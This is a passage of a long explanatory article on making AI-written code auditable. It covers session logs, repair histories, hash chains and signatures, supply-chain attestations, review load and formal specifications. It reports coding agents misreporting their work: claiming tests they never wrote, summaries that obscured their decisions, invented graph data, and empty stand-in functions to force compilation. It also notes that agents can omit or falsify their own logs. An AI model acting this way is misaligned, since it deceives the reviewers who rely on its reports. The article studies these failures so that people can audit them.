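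An ordinary transcript doesn't always show whether an action happened. In Jarmak's example, which resembles the shop's bug, an agent appears to send the same payment instruction twice, but the transcript doesn't show whether the payment service carried out both instructions or one instruction produced two entries. A better log has separate entries for sending a request, receiving the service's confirmation and saving the result. If the program crashes in between, an investigator can see from the missing entries what to check with the service.

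The case for all of this rests on reasoning about design. Jarmak cites practitioners who found structured logs useful in settling disputes about failures, but cites no controlled study of whether such logs shorten investigations or lead to better code.

### Storing the failure behind each repair

TraceCoder, built by Alssadi and colleagues, produces part of such a record automatically. A model writes a program, a model writes tests for it, and the system runs the tests. When a test fails, the coding model repairs the program for up to six rounds.

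Each time a repair changes a snippet, TraceCoder keeps the old version and stores the new one with the name of the failed test, the round number and the failure message. Every snippet has a permanent key that fixes its place in the file, so its history stays attached when other lines move.

In one of the paper's examples, a program that converts numbers to Roman numerals turned 4 into IIII because its table had no entry for IV, so the model added one. A maintainer who later looks at the table can see the test that failed, with the expected IV and the actual IIII. The failure message comes from the software that ran the test, so the model can't reword it. TraceCoder also stores the model's explanation of the problem word for word, but that is still the model's own account.

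Alssadi and colleagues tried the system on 30 small Python tasks, with Grok-3-beta writing the code and DeepSeek-V3 writing the tests. On average, 30% of a program's snippets had a repair history. In an earlier run of 20 tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote both the code and the tests, and the average was 20.7%.

The 30% average may be too high. The paper reports that 18 of the 30 programs passed their first tests without repair, but its results list a repair history for a quarter of the snippets in seven of those 18. Without these histories, the average would be about 24%.

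The percentage doesn't measure how well TraceCoder explains code, because a better model would lower it by making fewer mistakes. The remaining 70% of snippets have no recorded reason, and the retry limit would probably be one of them. The agent wrote the limit of 3 in a single edit and no test failed, so TraceCoder would have nothing to store unless one of its own tests happened to simulate a lost confirmation.

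A stored failure can also mislead. If a repair changes five snippets, TraceCoder attaches the failure to all five, even if one was only reformatted. In several tasks the generated test itself was wrong. One test expected a program that prints Fibonacci numbers to print 0 when the user had asked for no numbers. It should have printed nothing. According to the paper, the failure stays attached to the code even after the test is corrected.

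### Stating the goal before the code exists

TraceCoder records why code changed, not what it was for in the first place. Huang, Zhou and Lyu (2026), in *AuditCoder*, present a system that writes down the purpose first:

1. A model divides the task into subgoals and gives each one a permanent identifier.
2. It writes a contract for each subgoal, covering the inputs, what must be true before and after the code runs, and what to check.
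3. Models write the code, and the system assigns every function or other unit of code to exactly one subgoal.
4. Check results and later repairs go into the record under the same identifier.

When a program fails, the system applies fixed rules to the evidence to select the subgoals that seem responsible. It may then change only the code that belongs to those subgoals. It keeps the repair if the results improve and otherwise restores the earlier version.

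A reviewer could trace the payments fix from requirement to code much as they would under DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, but here a model writes both the requirements and the code.

Huang and colleagues tested AuditCoder on 200 programming problems. With a DeepSeek model, 89.0% of its final programs passed the hidden tests, compared with 87.0% for CodeSim, another system that plans and debugs programs, so keeping the records didn't noticeably harm the code. On average, 97.25% of a task's lowest-level subgoals had an entry in all four fields the researchers examined: code, contract, source of the inputs and check results.

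The researchers call this "field completeness, not semantic correctness", and their results show how large the difference can be. Of the 200 programs, 22 failed the hidden tests. The average shortfall of 2.75% adds up to 200 × 0.0275 = 5.5 full records' worth of missing fields. Even if all the missing fields belonged to failed programs, the records for those 22 programs would still be 1 − 5.5/22 = 75% complete on average.

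A completed field can still contain a false reason. If the planning model wrote "limit retries to 3, the usual convention", the contract field would count as complete even if the model had chosen the number for another reason. AuditCoder's checks on individual subgoals wouldn't establish whether the stated reason was true, because in these tests they were a model's judgments. Only the checks on the whole program involved running it.

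A separate experiment gives better evidence that the links are correct. Huang and colleagues planted one fault in each of 100 working programs and had AuditCoder select which subgoals to repair. It selected subgoals in 93 cases, and manual inspection found that the selection included the faulty one in 88 of those. For small programs, then, the identifiers usually lead to the right code. They haven't tested the system on large projects with many connected files, or measured whether the records help human reviewers.

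### Session logs under a nuclear quality plan

Bhave and colleagues kept records of ordinary coding agents working on their program TMAP8, which has much stricter rules because it follows a nuclear quality-assurance plan. TMAP8 simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, moves through the materials of a fusion reactor. In April and May 2026, the project accepted two new validation cases, which compare the program's results with published experiments. Claude Code helped with one and Codex with the other.

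Each agent had to ask for an issue number before it began. An issue is an entry in a project's task list, and in this project it has to describe the purpose of the change, the reasons for the design and the expected effects. The developers also kept the session logs with the project and linked them to the commits, of which the Codex case alone took about 70. A reader can therefore trace a line of code to its commit, then to the issue and the conversation.

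Raw session logs are tedious to read, so the project also had AI write summaries of them. Bhave and colleagues report that these summaries "abbreviated or obscured the agent's actual decision-making in notable ways". They don't count the omissions or give examples, but their finding is consistent with other research on agents' reports about their own work. An auditor who received only the summaries would be unable to spot the gaps.

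The full logs didn't prevent mistakes either. In the Claude Code case, the agent left a term out of an equation because the published paper was ambiguous about it, and the simulation then overestimated the amount of trapped tritium. Human review and testing caught the error. In the Codex case, the agent had to read data points off a graph and made some of them up without expressing any doubt, so the developers read the graph by hand. A log can help a reviewer find when such an error entered the code and which source it came from, but it takes someone who knows the physics to recognise the error.

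### Why a prompt isn't enough

Bhave and colleagues put their record-keeping rules in `AGENTS.md`, a file of project instructions for coding agents. In long sessions, the agents overlooked some of these instructions. The researchers recommend enforcing essential rules with a Git hook, a script that Git runs before it accepts a commit. The hook can copy the session log into the commit automatically.

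A larger study, *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026), also found that agents often disregard requests of this kind. It examined logging statements, the lines of code that write messages about what a program is doing as it runs. Logging statements differ from session records, but developers want them for a similar reason, to investigate problems later.

The study covered 4,550 agent pull requests in 81 projects. Agents failed to comply with 67% of constructive requests about logging, such as adding a log statement, and more specific wording didn't help. People made 72.5% of the later repairs to logging, mostly without raising the problem in code review.

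Explicit instructions about logging were rare, at 4.7%, so the 67% failure rate probably comes from a fairly small number of requests. Agents may also be better at writing a decision record than at adding logging statements in the right places. But a company that needs a record of every change can't depend on a method that fails anywhere near this often.

Developers can skip a hook on their own machines, so the server that receives the changes should repeat the check. A hook can require text in the "reason" field, but it can't tell whether the text explains the change, and agents and hurried developers will soon learn to write vague phrases such as "improve payment reliability". A human reviewer has to judge the reasons and send back those that explain nothing. Hooks are best for saving what software can observe, such as logs, versions and test results.

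### What the records cost

Storage is the easiest overhead to control. TraceCoder's databases averaged about 50 KB per task, excluding one anomaly of more than 5 MB. The amount depends heavily on how much the model writes. With Gemini, the stored history took up more than five times as much space as the code, whereas Alssadi and colleagues reported 22% to 28% of the code's size for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

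Real coding sessions produce larger logs because they include the files the agent read. Suppose a company has 50 developers who each run 10 sessions a day, and each session's log takes up 0.5 MB. Over 250 working days, the logs would take up 50 × 10 × 250 × 0.5 MB = 62,500 MB, or 62.5 GB. A server can store that cheaply, but a Git repository is a worse place for it because developers normally download a project's whole history.

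Bhave and colleagues suggest keeping full logs of recent work and simplified or compressed versions of older logs. Lossless compression is harmless, but simplification carries the same risk as the summaries. This matters because people tend to ask about old code only after its authors have left or forgotten the details.

Secrets in the session log are a more serious problem. While fixing the payments code, the agent may have opened a settings file that contains the password for the bank's service. The developer may have pasted in a customer's complaint with the customer's name and order number. The password and the complaint would both end up in the log. If she commits the log to Git and deletes it a week later, it will still be in the project's history, and the company will have to change the password.

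Jarmak recommends different rules for different fields, so that a company can restrict access to some, encrypt others and permanently remove passwords. The log should show where information has been removed, because otherwise an auditor can't tell whether the company withheld it or nobody recorded it.

Session logs also make it easier to monitor developers, as some of Tracybot's survey participants feared. Jarmak points out that a central store of logs gives considerable power to whoever can search it. Neither source measures how often companies misuse such records. Still, developers who fear monitoring may use a chatbot in the browser instead, and the company then loses the records it wanted.

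One sensible compromise is to let the whole team read the decision records but allow access to a full session only when someone is investigating a particular change. The company should also record who opens each session, and tell developers that it does.

Finally, nobody will read most of these logs. Models can help search them, but Jarmak cites a 2025 test in which the best model located the problems in only 11% of 148 logs that experts had annotated. Today's models would probably do better, but a company shouldn't save everything in the hope that a model will make sense of it later.

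Jarmak suggests starting by reading the twenty most recent failed runs from beginning to end. The first question that a reader can't answer from the log shows which field to add. After the next duplicate charge at the shop, somebody would soon ask whether the agent had considered checking for an existing charge. If the log doesn't show this, the team should start recording rejected options.

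## What makes the record reliable enough for an audit?

The payments log could hold every field an investigator might want and still be poor evidence, because it is a text file on the laptop of the developer whose work it describes. An auditor should put four tests to it:

- Is it complete? It should contain all 22 tool calls, and the developer should have handed over every session that contributed to the change.
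- Is it unaltered? Nobody should have been able to edit it unnoticed since the day of the session.
- Does it belong to the code that shipped? A perfect log is little use if somebody reworked `retry.py` by hand before the release.
- Did something other than the agent make it? An agent that writes its own log can leave things out, as its summaries often do.

Cryptography handles the second test well and helps with the third. It does much less for the other two.

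### Chaining the entries

A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, always gives 64 characters, and nobody has found two different texts that give the same hash. If the auditor has the log's hash from the day of the session, she can recompute it today and see whether the log has changed.

A hash chain does this entry by entry. Each new hash covers the new record and the hash before it:

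h(n) = H(h(n−1), record n)

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a simplified one. A number stands for each record, and H multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the record's number and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts from h(0) = 0.

| Entry | Record | Number | Hash | Hash if entry 2 is changed to "5 to 4" (number 54) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads `client.py` | 12 | 12 | 12 |
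| 2 | Agent cuts the limit from 5 to 3 | 53 | 37 | 38 |
| 3 | Existing tests pass | 40 | 99 | 06 |

The second hash is 7 × 12 + 53 = 137, which leaves 37. The third is 7 × 37 + 40 = 299, which leaves 99.

Suppose the developer later changes entry 2 to "5 to 4" but leaves the hashes alone. The auditor recomputes the second hash, gets 38 where the log has 37, and knows somebody has tampered with the file at that point. If the developer also replaces the 37 with 38, the third hash no longer matches.

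But she can replace that hash too. The resulting chain, 12, 38, 06, is consistent, and a program could rebuild a real chain of 22 entries in a fraction of a second. Deleting the end of the chain is even easier. If she deletes entry 3, the remaining hashes, 12 and 37, are still correct, and the file contains no sign of a third entry.

The auditor can catch both tricks only if the latest hash, 99, is also stored somewhere the developer can't change it, such as a company server that accepts new hashes and never replaces old ones. The server should receive a hash after every entry, because if it gets only one at the end of the session, the developer or the agent can change any entry before then.

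### What a signature adds

A digital signature shows who vouches for a record. The signer creates the signature with a private key and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. Signing the final hash of a chain covers every entry in it. If the developer then rebuilds the chain, the old signature no longer matches, and she needs the private key to make a new one.

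The signature doesn't make the entries true. If entry 3 had been "new tests added, all pass", the hashes would still have matched and the signature would still have been valid. Who holds the key also matters a great deal.

agentdiff, an open-source tool that records which agent wrote which lines, shows how this can go in practice. It can sign each record with a key that it keeps on the developer's own machine. The file's permissions let only her user account read the key, but a coding agent normally runs under that same account. Either of them could therefore write a false record and sign it. The tool also lets the agent submit its own statement of intent, a list of the files it read and a trust score, and the signature covers those along with everything else.

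Two more details would worry an auditor. By default, agentdiff only warns about a missing signature, and a company has to turn on a stricter setting to reject unsigned records. It also stores its records outside the project's ordinary branches so that the rules protecting those branches never block an upload, but presumably those rules can't stop anyone from overwriting the records either.

A company gets more from signatures if a separate service holds the key and the agent can't reach it.

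### The draft standard for agent conversations

Each coding agent has its own log format, so an auditor with five agents to examine needs five sets of tools. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, propose a common format with a signature around it. Their version of 31 August 2026 has five types of entry:

| Entry type | Example from the payments session |
|---|---|
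| Message | The developer's request, or the agent's closing summary |
| Tool call | Replace lines 41 to 70 of `retry.py` |
| Tool result | Edit succeeded |
| Reasoning | The model's remark that `client.py` allows three attempts |
| System event | Session started |

The format requires a name and an input for every tool call and an output for every tool result. The identifier that links a result to its call is optional, and so are timestamps, so a record can follow the format without showing when the tests ran. If the model's vendor doesn't reveal the reasoning, it may appear in encrypted form, which lets the auditor confirm that the text existed but not read it. Another part of the format attributes lines of code to a conversation, much as Agent Trace does, but nobody has yet validated that part against real session data.

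The gaps in the record come partly from the agents' own logs. An earlier working copy of *Verifiable Agent Conversations* (Birkholz and Heldt, 2026) drew on 1,452 sessions from five coding agents. Cursor's logs had no timestamps, session identifiers or model names, so the conversion program made up a session identifier and entered the model as "unknown". If a company signs such a record, the signature covers the invented identifier as well as the real tool calls.

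The draft signs each record using COSE_Sign1, an existing standard for an envelope with one signature. The signature covers the whole record, so removing the last entry invalidates the signature. It doesn't cover the envelope's "unprotected header", where the draft puts a summary with the session's identifier, the agent's vendor and the start and end times. Anyone could change that summary without invalidating the signature, so an auditor should take these details from the signed record.

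In the security section of their draft, Birkholz and colleagues warn that a valid signature doesn't guarantee that a record is truthful, and that nobody can detect a change made before signing. The draft calls for signing at the end of the conversation or at fixed checkpoints, so a long session signed only once leaves a long period in which entries can be changed without detection. Someone who controls the signing machine's clock can backdate entries, and an agent that controls its own recording can omit or falsify them.

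The proposed remedies all rely on an outside party. A timestamping service can confirm that a record existed at a given time, and a public or shared log that only allows additions can issue a receipt for it. The receipt makes it hard to replace the record later, but it doesn't help with sessions the developer never submitted.

Slides promoting the draft at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, included the claim "Cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior". The claim is wrong, and it contradicts the draft's own security section.

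The draft is a long way from being a standard. According to the IETF agenda, Birkholz was due to present it on 16 March 2026 at a session that directs new proposals to a suitable group. In July, the group that works on vCon, a format for storing conversations such as customer service calls, discussed it. According to the minutes (IETF, 2026), one participant, Jonathan Rosenberg, strongly supported the draft and wanted tool calls and reasoning to apply to human agents as well. Another asked whether the record should include the system prompt and the tools available to the agent, which an auditor would want. The group agreed to explore how to combine the two formats, but the minutes don't show that it adopted the draft.

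Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and each version expires after at most six months. This one is still a work in progress, even if a vendor advertises compliance with it.

### What SLSA and in-toto attest

Software supply-chain frameworks address whether the shop's server is running the code from the session, which neither a hash chain nor a signed conversation shows. In-toto provides a general format for signed statements about software. Each statement contains a hash that identifies a file, the type of claim, and the claim itself. SLSA defines specific claims and levels of assurance.

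SLSA's build track covers how source code becomes the finished package, or artefact. For the shop, the build service would issue a statement giving the package's hash, the commit it was built from and the build instructions used. The levels differ in how hard this statement is to fake. Level 1 requires only that it exist. At level 2, a hosted build service signs it, which guards against tampering after the build. Level 3 requires a hardened service that also guards against tampering during the build.

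The source track in version 1.2 of the SLSA specification covers how a project controls changes to its code. Level 2 covers the history and provenance of each revision. Level 3 covers technical controls that the project enforces continuously, such as requiring every change to pass certain checks. Level 4 adds review by a second person.

SLSA and in-toto don't require anyone to record prompts or model versions. A team could reach the top level of both SLSA tracks with code written entirely by an agent and no saved prompts. SLSA only recommends a format for its provenance statements. Vendors sometimes imply that these frameworks require a record of the AI's part in the code. For example, agentdiff's documentation claims that SLSA and similar frameworks "increasingly expect" signed statements of authorship.

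The misunderstanding comes from the word "generated" in an early draft of SLSA's source track. The draft covered a revision's provenance, including how it was generated and who contributed. In SLSA, "generated" refers to how a revision entered the repository, but someone selling AI attribution may take it to mean that a model wrote the code.

The one exception is a build that itself calls a model with a prompt supplied by an outside user. At build level 3, the provenance has to list every input that such a user can set, so it would have to include the prompt. This doesn't apply to an agent that edits `retry.py` on a laptop the day before, because that edit happens outside the build.

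A company can still use these formats for AI records. In-toto allows new types of claim, so the company could define one that records the model, the session's hash and the commit. SLSA also provides a common way to express verified properties that don't fit its tracks. The payment card industry comes closest to expecting such records. Birkholz and colleagues quote its guidance on AI, which recommends logs that make prompts and reasoning auditable "where possible". That guidance is about AI used in payment systems, and it isn't clear that it covers an agent that only helped write one.

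### Can an auditor run the session again?

An auditor can learn little about whether the log is genuine by sending the same prompt to the same model, because the model usually returns different code even when the log is genuine.

Models choose each token partly at random. A setting called temperature, T, controls how much:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the model's score for token i. Suppose the only candidates for the retry limit are `3`, with a score of 2, and `4`, with a score of 1. The model picks `3` about 73% of the time at T = 1 and about 88% of the time at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the probability of picking `3` approaches 100%.

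Even at temperature zero, a model often gives different outputs for the same prompt because of rounding. Computers round after each step of a sum, so the order of the steps can change the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A vendor's server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the sums inside the model. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference that small can change which one the model picks, and everything after that token may then differ too.

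For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent an open-weight Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens" and 8 as "New York City". When the team rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly.

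That test used prose. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested code generation on 829 programming problems and found that setting the temperature to zero reduced the variation but didn't remove it. The models it tested are old, but the rounding problem remains wherever a vendor hasn't fixed it.

A rerun is less likely to match the original when the session has many steps. If each of the agent's 22 tool calls had a 99% chance of matching, and the chances were independent, the whole session would match 0.99²² ≈ 80% of the time. At 95% per call, it would match only 32% of the time. The vendor may also have retired the model, and a package the agent downloaded in May could have a new version by October.

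So a second run can't show whether somebody forged the log, since it could choose 4 even if the log is genuine, or 3 even if the log is forged. The repeated tests of the constant in `client.py` don't have this problem, because they compare what the model tends to do over many runs.

An auditor can re-check the parts that don't involve the model by applying the edits from the saved tool calls to the old files and running the tests again. For this to work, each test result has to identify what was tested and how. Jarmak recommends binding each verdict to the version of the code, the version of the checking software and the environment in which it ran.

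### From the running build back to the prompt

Suppose a customer complains that the shop charged her twice on 20 May 2026, and an auditor wants to know how the retry limit came to be 3. The auditor starts with the program that charged the customer and works backwards.

1. She hashes the package that the shop says was running that day and looks for a signed build statement with the same hash. A match ties the package to one commit. She still relies on the build service to have told the truth, and on the shop to have given her the right package.
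2. She opens that commit and finds `MAX_RETRIES = 3` on line 48. Git's commits form a hash chain of their own, so if the contents match the commit's hash, nobody has altered them since. The author's name proves very little, because Git lets people type any name they like unless the project insists on signed commits.
3. She looks up the approval on the code-hosting site and compares the approved files with the merged ones. Comparing commit hashes isn't enough, since a squash changes them. If the files match, a particular account approved this exact code. Whether its owner read it is another matter.
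4. She follows the commit's note to the session log and checks the log's final hash against the one on the company's server. Then she applies the recorded edits to the previous version of `retry.py`. If the result matches the commit exactly, the log accounts for the whole change to that file. If it doesn't, somebody edited the file by hand or a session is missing.
5. She finds the test run at step 22 and repeats it on the same commit in the same environment. This confirms that the existing tests passed, though they still don't cover a lost confirmation.

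The fourth step is the most valuable because it checks the log against evidence the agent can't explain away. Most companies would fail this step today if their logs are still on developers' laptops and no server received a hash.

Even when the record is complete, the auditor depends on the vendor for some things. The model's name and version are text that the vendor's server sent back, and she can't independently check which model answered. She also relies on the vendor for any summary of the reasoning, and often for the harness that recorded the tool calls. The agent may also be able to edit the log, since it can run commands on the machine where the log is stored.

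A company can reduce this dependence by routing its agents' requests through its own server and keeping a copy of everything that passes through. Because the harness resends the conversation each time it calls the model, the copy would include the results of earlier tool calls as well as the prompts. The best available check that the developer's log is complete is to compare it with the number of calls in this copy. The auditor would still have to trust the vendor about which model was used.

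## What can justify the code when the model's reasons are unknown?

Even a complete, signed log may not show why the agent chose 3, but the developer can still check whether the shop charges people twice. This suggests a simpler standard for AI-written code, where a team would accept a change if it does what it should and a responsible person understands it, whatever led the model to write it.

### The case for judging the code

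Linus Torvalds takes a position close to this standard. He holds that kernel contributors must understand their code, whatever tools they use. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds posts his first AI-assisted patch to the Linux kernel* reports that he likens language models to compilers and editors.

Projects already depend on human-written code whose reasons nobody remembers. Phoronix's *Linus Torvalds "Did What I Preach", Used AI To Make Code Decipherable* describes a bug report about a 2013 kernel library. The report included a fix, but Torvalds found the code too obscure to follow. He used a model to split the hardest functions into smaller ones, then tested the result. Without needing the original author's reasons, he confirmed the reported bug and found three more, all as old as the library.

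Compilers are an imperfect comparison because they translate code whose meaning the programming language defines. A coding agent has to decide what a request like "stop the duplicate charges" means, so someone has to check the agent's interpretation as well as its code.

A stronger objection is that the code's good behaviour doesn't explain why a team chose one acceptable design over another. Suppose the developer replaces the payments fix with one that works. The program could check with the bank before each retry whether the charge went through, or send the same payment number with every attempt so that the bank ignores repeats. Both would pass the lost-confirmation test.

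The developer chooses the first option, and two years later the shop moves to a bank that doesn't answer such questions. The maintainer wants to use payment numbers instead. He needs to know whether the team never considered them or rejected them for a reason that still applies, such as slow retries arriving after the bank has stopped storing the number. He can't learn this from tests of the existing design.

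This objection is right that maintainers need reasons, but they need the team's reasons, not the model's. A maintainer can work from a note about the bank's limits even if nobody ever learns why the model suggested the first design.

### When the tests share the mistake

Suppose the developer notices that the agent never added the tests it reported, and sends it back to write one:

```python
def test_stops_after_three_retries():
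    bank = FakeBank(rejects_everything=True)
    pay(order, bank)
    assert bank.requests == 4
```

The fake bank refuses every request without taking any money. The test checks that the new code sends one request and three retries, and it passes. A careful developer would also run the test on the old code to make sure that it detects the problem. It fails there, as it should, because the old code sends six requests. The agent based both the fix and the test on the mistaken assumption that fewer retries will stop the duplicate charges, so these results don't show that the fix works.

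The lost-confirmation test starts from the customers' complaint instead:

```python
def test_lost_confirmation_charges_once():
    bank = FakeBank(lost_confirmations=1)
    pay(order, bank)
    assert bank.charges == 1
```

The test fails on the new code because the bank charges the customer again when the program retries. Even this test could mislead if the agent also wrote `FakeBank`. A fake bank built on the assumption that banks ignore repeated requests will ignore them too, and the test will pass.

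Testing can be much less useful when the tests repeat the agent's mistakes. Suppose an agent misunderstands 100 requests, and independent tests would catch 80% of the misunderstandings, letting 20 through. If the tests repeat the agent's misunderstanding in half of the cases, those 50 get through along with 10 of the other 50, for a total of 60.

Tests can also mislead when the model writes only the code. In Jia and colleagues' experiment, lookup tables passed the visible tests. The best protection is for someone who hasn't seen the code to write a few tests from the original complaint and hide some of them from the model.

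### Human review when output doubles

A reviewer who understands the code can catch what the tests miss, if she has time to read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

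Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI probably explains only part of the increase. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same months, they estimated that AI had raised output to about 1.46 times its earlier level.

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Review changed accordingly.

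| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

If these shares and the total start from the same period, the number of pull requests no human reviewed rose about ninefold (3.1 × 32% / 11% ≈ 9).

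The usual signs of trouble didn't appear. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers describe as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that reverted, or undid, earlier changes fell slightly.

A flat revert rate is decent evidence against a large, sudden increase in changes so bad that developers quickly noticed and undid them. It can't rule out faults nobody has found, code that is becoming harder to maintain, or bugs that developers fixed with a new change instead of a revert. The researchers also looked for such fixes and found that, in the two weeks after an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. But the data didn't show whether a fix concerned the same code.

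The payments fix would probably never be reverted, because the shop is slightly better off with three retries than with five. The merge rate is even less informative than reverts, since it can stay high just because reviewers check less.

An approval without comment doesn't show whether the reviewer understood the code or even opened it. Reviewers who did comment seem to have taken AI-authored changes seriously. After the company set its target, these changes received about 9% more human comments than the same developers' other changes of similar size, and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merge.

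Evidence from public projects is also mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents received more comments on average than human ones, although those from all five were merged faster. *On Autopilot?* (2026), by contrast, found that 79.0% of merged pull requests that people made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little ownership of the code got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

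*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations. Reviewers were less likely to look at AI pull requests than at others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so it probably came from a few people who submitted a lot of AI-written code. Human comments per thousand lines fell for both AI and non-AI pull requests.

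These studies measure attention, but a reviewer can read a change attentively without understanding it. A company could test understanding by picking a few approved changes each month and asking the approver to predict what the code will do in a particular case. For the payments fix, the company might ask how many times the bank charges a customer if it loses two confirmations in a row. An answer of "once" would be wrong and would show that the reviewer didn't understand the code she approved.

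### AI review of kernel patches

Models now do much of the reviewing that people no longer do. One of the best-known examples is the Linux kernel's Sashiko, which Gushchin (2026) announced in March in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*. Google pays for the computing, and at launch Sashiko used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to review every patch sent to the kernel's main mailing list.

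Gushchin tested Sashiko on 1,000 recent kernel bugs and reports that it found 53% of them. Human reviewers had missed all 1,000, but this follows from how the bugs were chosen, since any bug a reviewer had caught would never have reached the kernel or the sample. The result is good evidence that Sashiko finds bugs people miss, but it doesn't show whether Sashiko or a human is the better reviewer.

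Gushchin acknowledges that false alarms are harder to measure. After reading some of Sashiko's reviews, he judged that it was "rarely dead wrong" but sometimes raised trivial points. *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (2026) compared one month of Sashiko's emails to kernel developers with emails from Syzbot, an automated system that looks for crashes by running the kernel on unusual inputs.

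| System | Emails that got a reply | Emails that led to a confirmed bug |
|---|---|---|
| Sashiko | 21.2% | 9.3% |
| Syzbot | 19.5% | 16.4% |

Assuming that developers confirmed bugs in their replies, they confirmed about 44% of the Sashiko reports they answered and 84% of the Syzbot reports they answered. Sashiko's false-alarm rate is unknown because nearly four in five of its emails got no answer. Syzbot's confirmation rate may be higher because it reports crashes that have already happened, while Sashiko's reports are based on reasoning about the code.

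The same paper presents ReproCue, a tool that tries to close this gap by writing a small program that triggers the bug Sashiko has described. A maintainer can run the program without trusting the model that found the bug. In one case, the faulty patch was already in the main kernel by the time ReproCue produced a working demonstration.

Kernel developers disagree about how much weight Sashiko's reviews deserve. In May, Kozlowski (2026) objected in *Stop false review statements* that Sashiko had added a tag that human reviewers use to vouch for a patch, and he complained about its false positives. Theodore Tso replied that developers had welcomed an earlier testing bot from Intel because its reports were useful and it raised few false alarms, and that they should treat Sashiko the same way. The two positions are compatible if developers treat Sashiko's findings as leads to check and don't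 take a lack of findings as approval.

How independent a model's review is depends on what the reviewer shares with the model that wrote the code. A second agent running the same model may well make the same mistake. Using a different model reduces that risk, but doesn't remove it if both models learned from much of the same code. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that the kernel project now runs several leading models on each patch to filter out invented problems. That should reduce false alarms, since two models are unlikely to invent the same bug, but it helps less with bugs that all the models overlook.

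Reviewers can also rely on the same misleading source. If the pull request incorrectly describes a lower limit as the fix for duplicate charges, every model that reads it starts from the same wrong idea. The company could give one reviewer the customers' complaint and the code, but not the agent's description.

### What a proof would cover

With a limit of 3, the payments program sends at most four requests. Each can succeed, fail before the bank takes the money, or fail afterwards because the confirmation gets lost. The program stops at the first success, so there are 31 possible sequences, and 22 of them charge the customer more than once. The agent's test runs one of the 31, in which the bank never takes any money.

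A proof can cover every retry limit at once. The team writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, in a language that software can check. The model then writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification. A proof checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. It doesn't matter why the model wrote the code or whether it also wrote the proof, because the checker would reject a faulty proof from anyone.

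The difficulty moves to the specification. A first attempt might contain two rules:

1. The bank charges each order at most once.
2. If the program reports "paid", the bank has charged the order.

A program that never contacts the bank and always reports "failed" obeys both rules, so a model given only those rules could write a program that provably satisfies them but never completes a sale. The team therefore needs a third rule, for example that the program reports "paid" whenever the card is valid and the connection to the bank works.

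The proof also needs assumptions about the bank. Suppose the program checks with the bank before each retry to see whether a charge went through, and the specification assumes that the answer is always up to date. If the real bank takes a minute to update its records, the proof is still valid but doesn't apply to that bank, and the program can retry too early and charge the customer again.

Somebody who knows the business therefore has to justify the rules and the assumptions. Doing this instead of justifying the code directly is still worthwhile when the specification is much shorter than the code, as it is here, but not for something like the layout of a web page, where a full specification might be as long as the program and just as hard to check.

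### Porting Bun

The largest public test of these methods is a translation of Bun, a program for running JavaScript. In May 2026 its creator, Sumner, used up to 64 copies of Claude at a time to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. The work took 11 days and added just over a million lines, far more than anyone could read in that time. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains why he accepted the result. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so this is a vendor's account of its own product.

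Sumner's main evidence was Bun's existing test suite. The tests are written in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could check both versions. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. He reports that all the tests passed on every platform, that nobody skipped or deleted any, and that he made sure they were actually running. Because the suite already described how Bun should behave, the agents couldn't build their own misunderstandings into it.

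Rust's compiler supplied a limited kind of proof. It rejects ordinary Rust code that uses memory after releasing it, a fault behind many of Bun's earlier crashes. About 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't give that guarantee. Code can also compile without working. When Sumner told the agents to get the code to compile, they began replacing functions that had errors with empty stand-ins.

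Two more copies of Claude reviewed each piece of work without seeing the writer's reasoning, and were instructed to assume the code was wrong. One caught code that compiled but freed memory that another library was still using. Sumner checked whether these reviewers were catching real discrepancies, and compared much of the code with the Zig original himself. He understood the design and sampled the details, which is probably as much as one person could do with a million lines.

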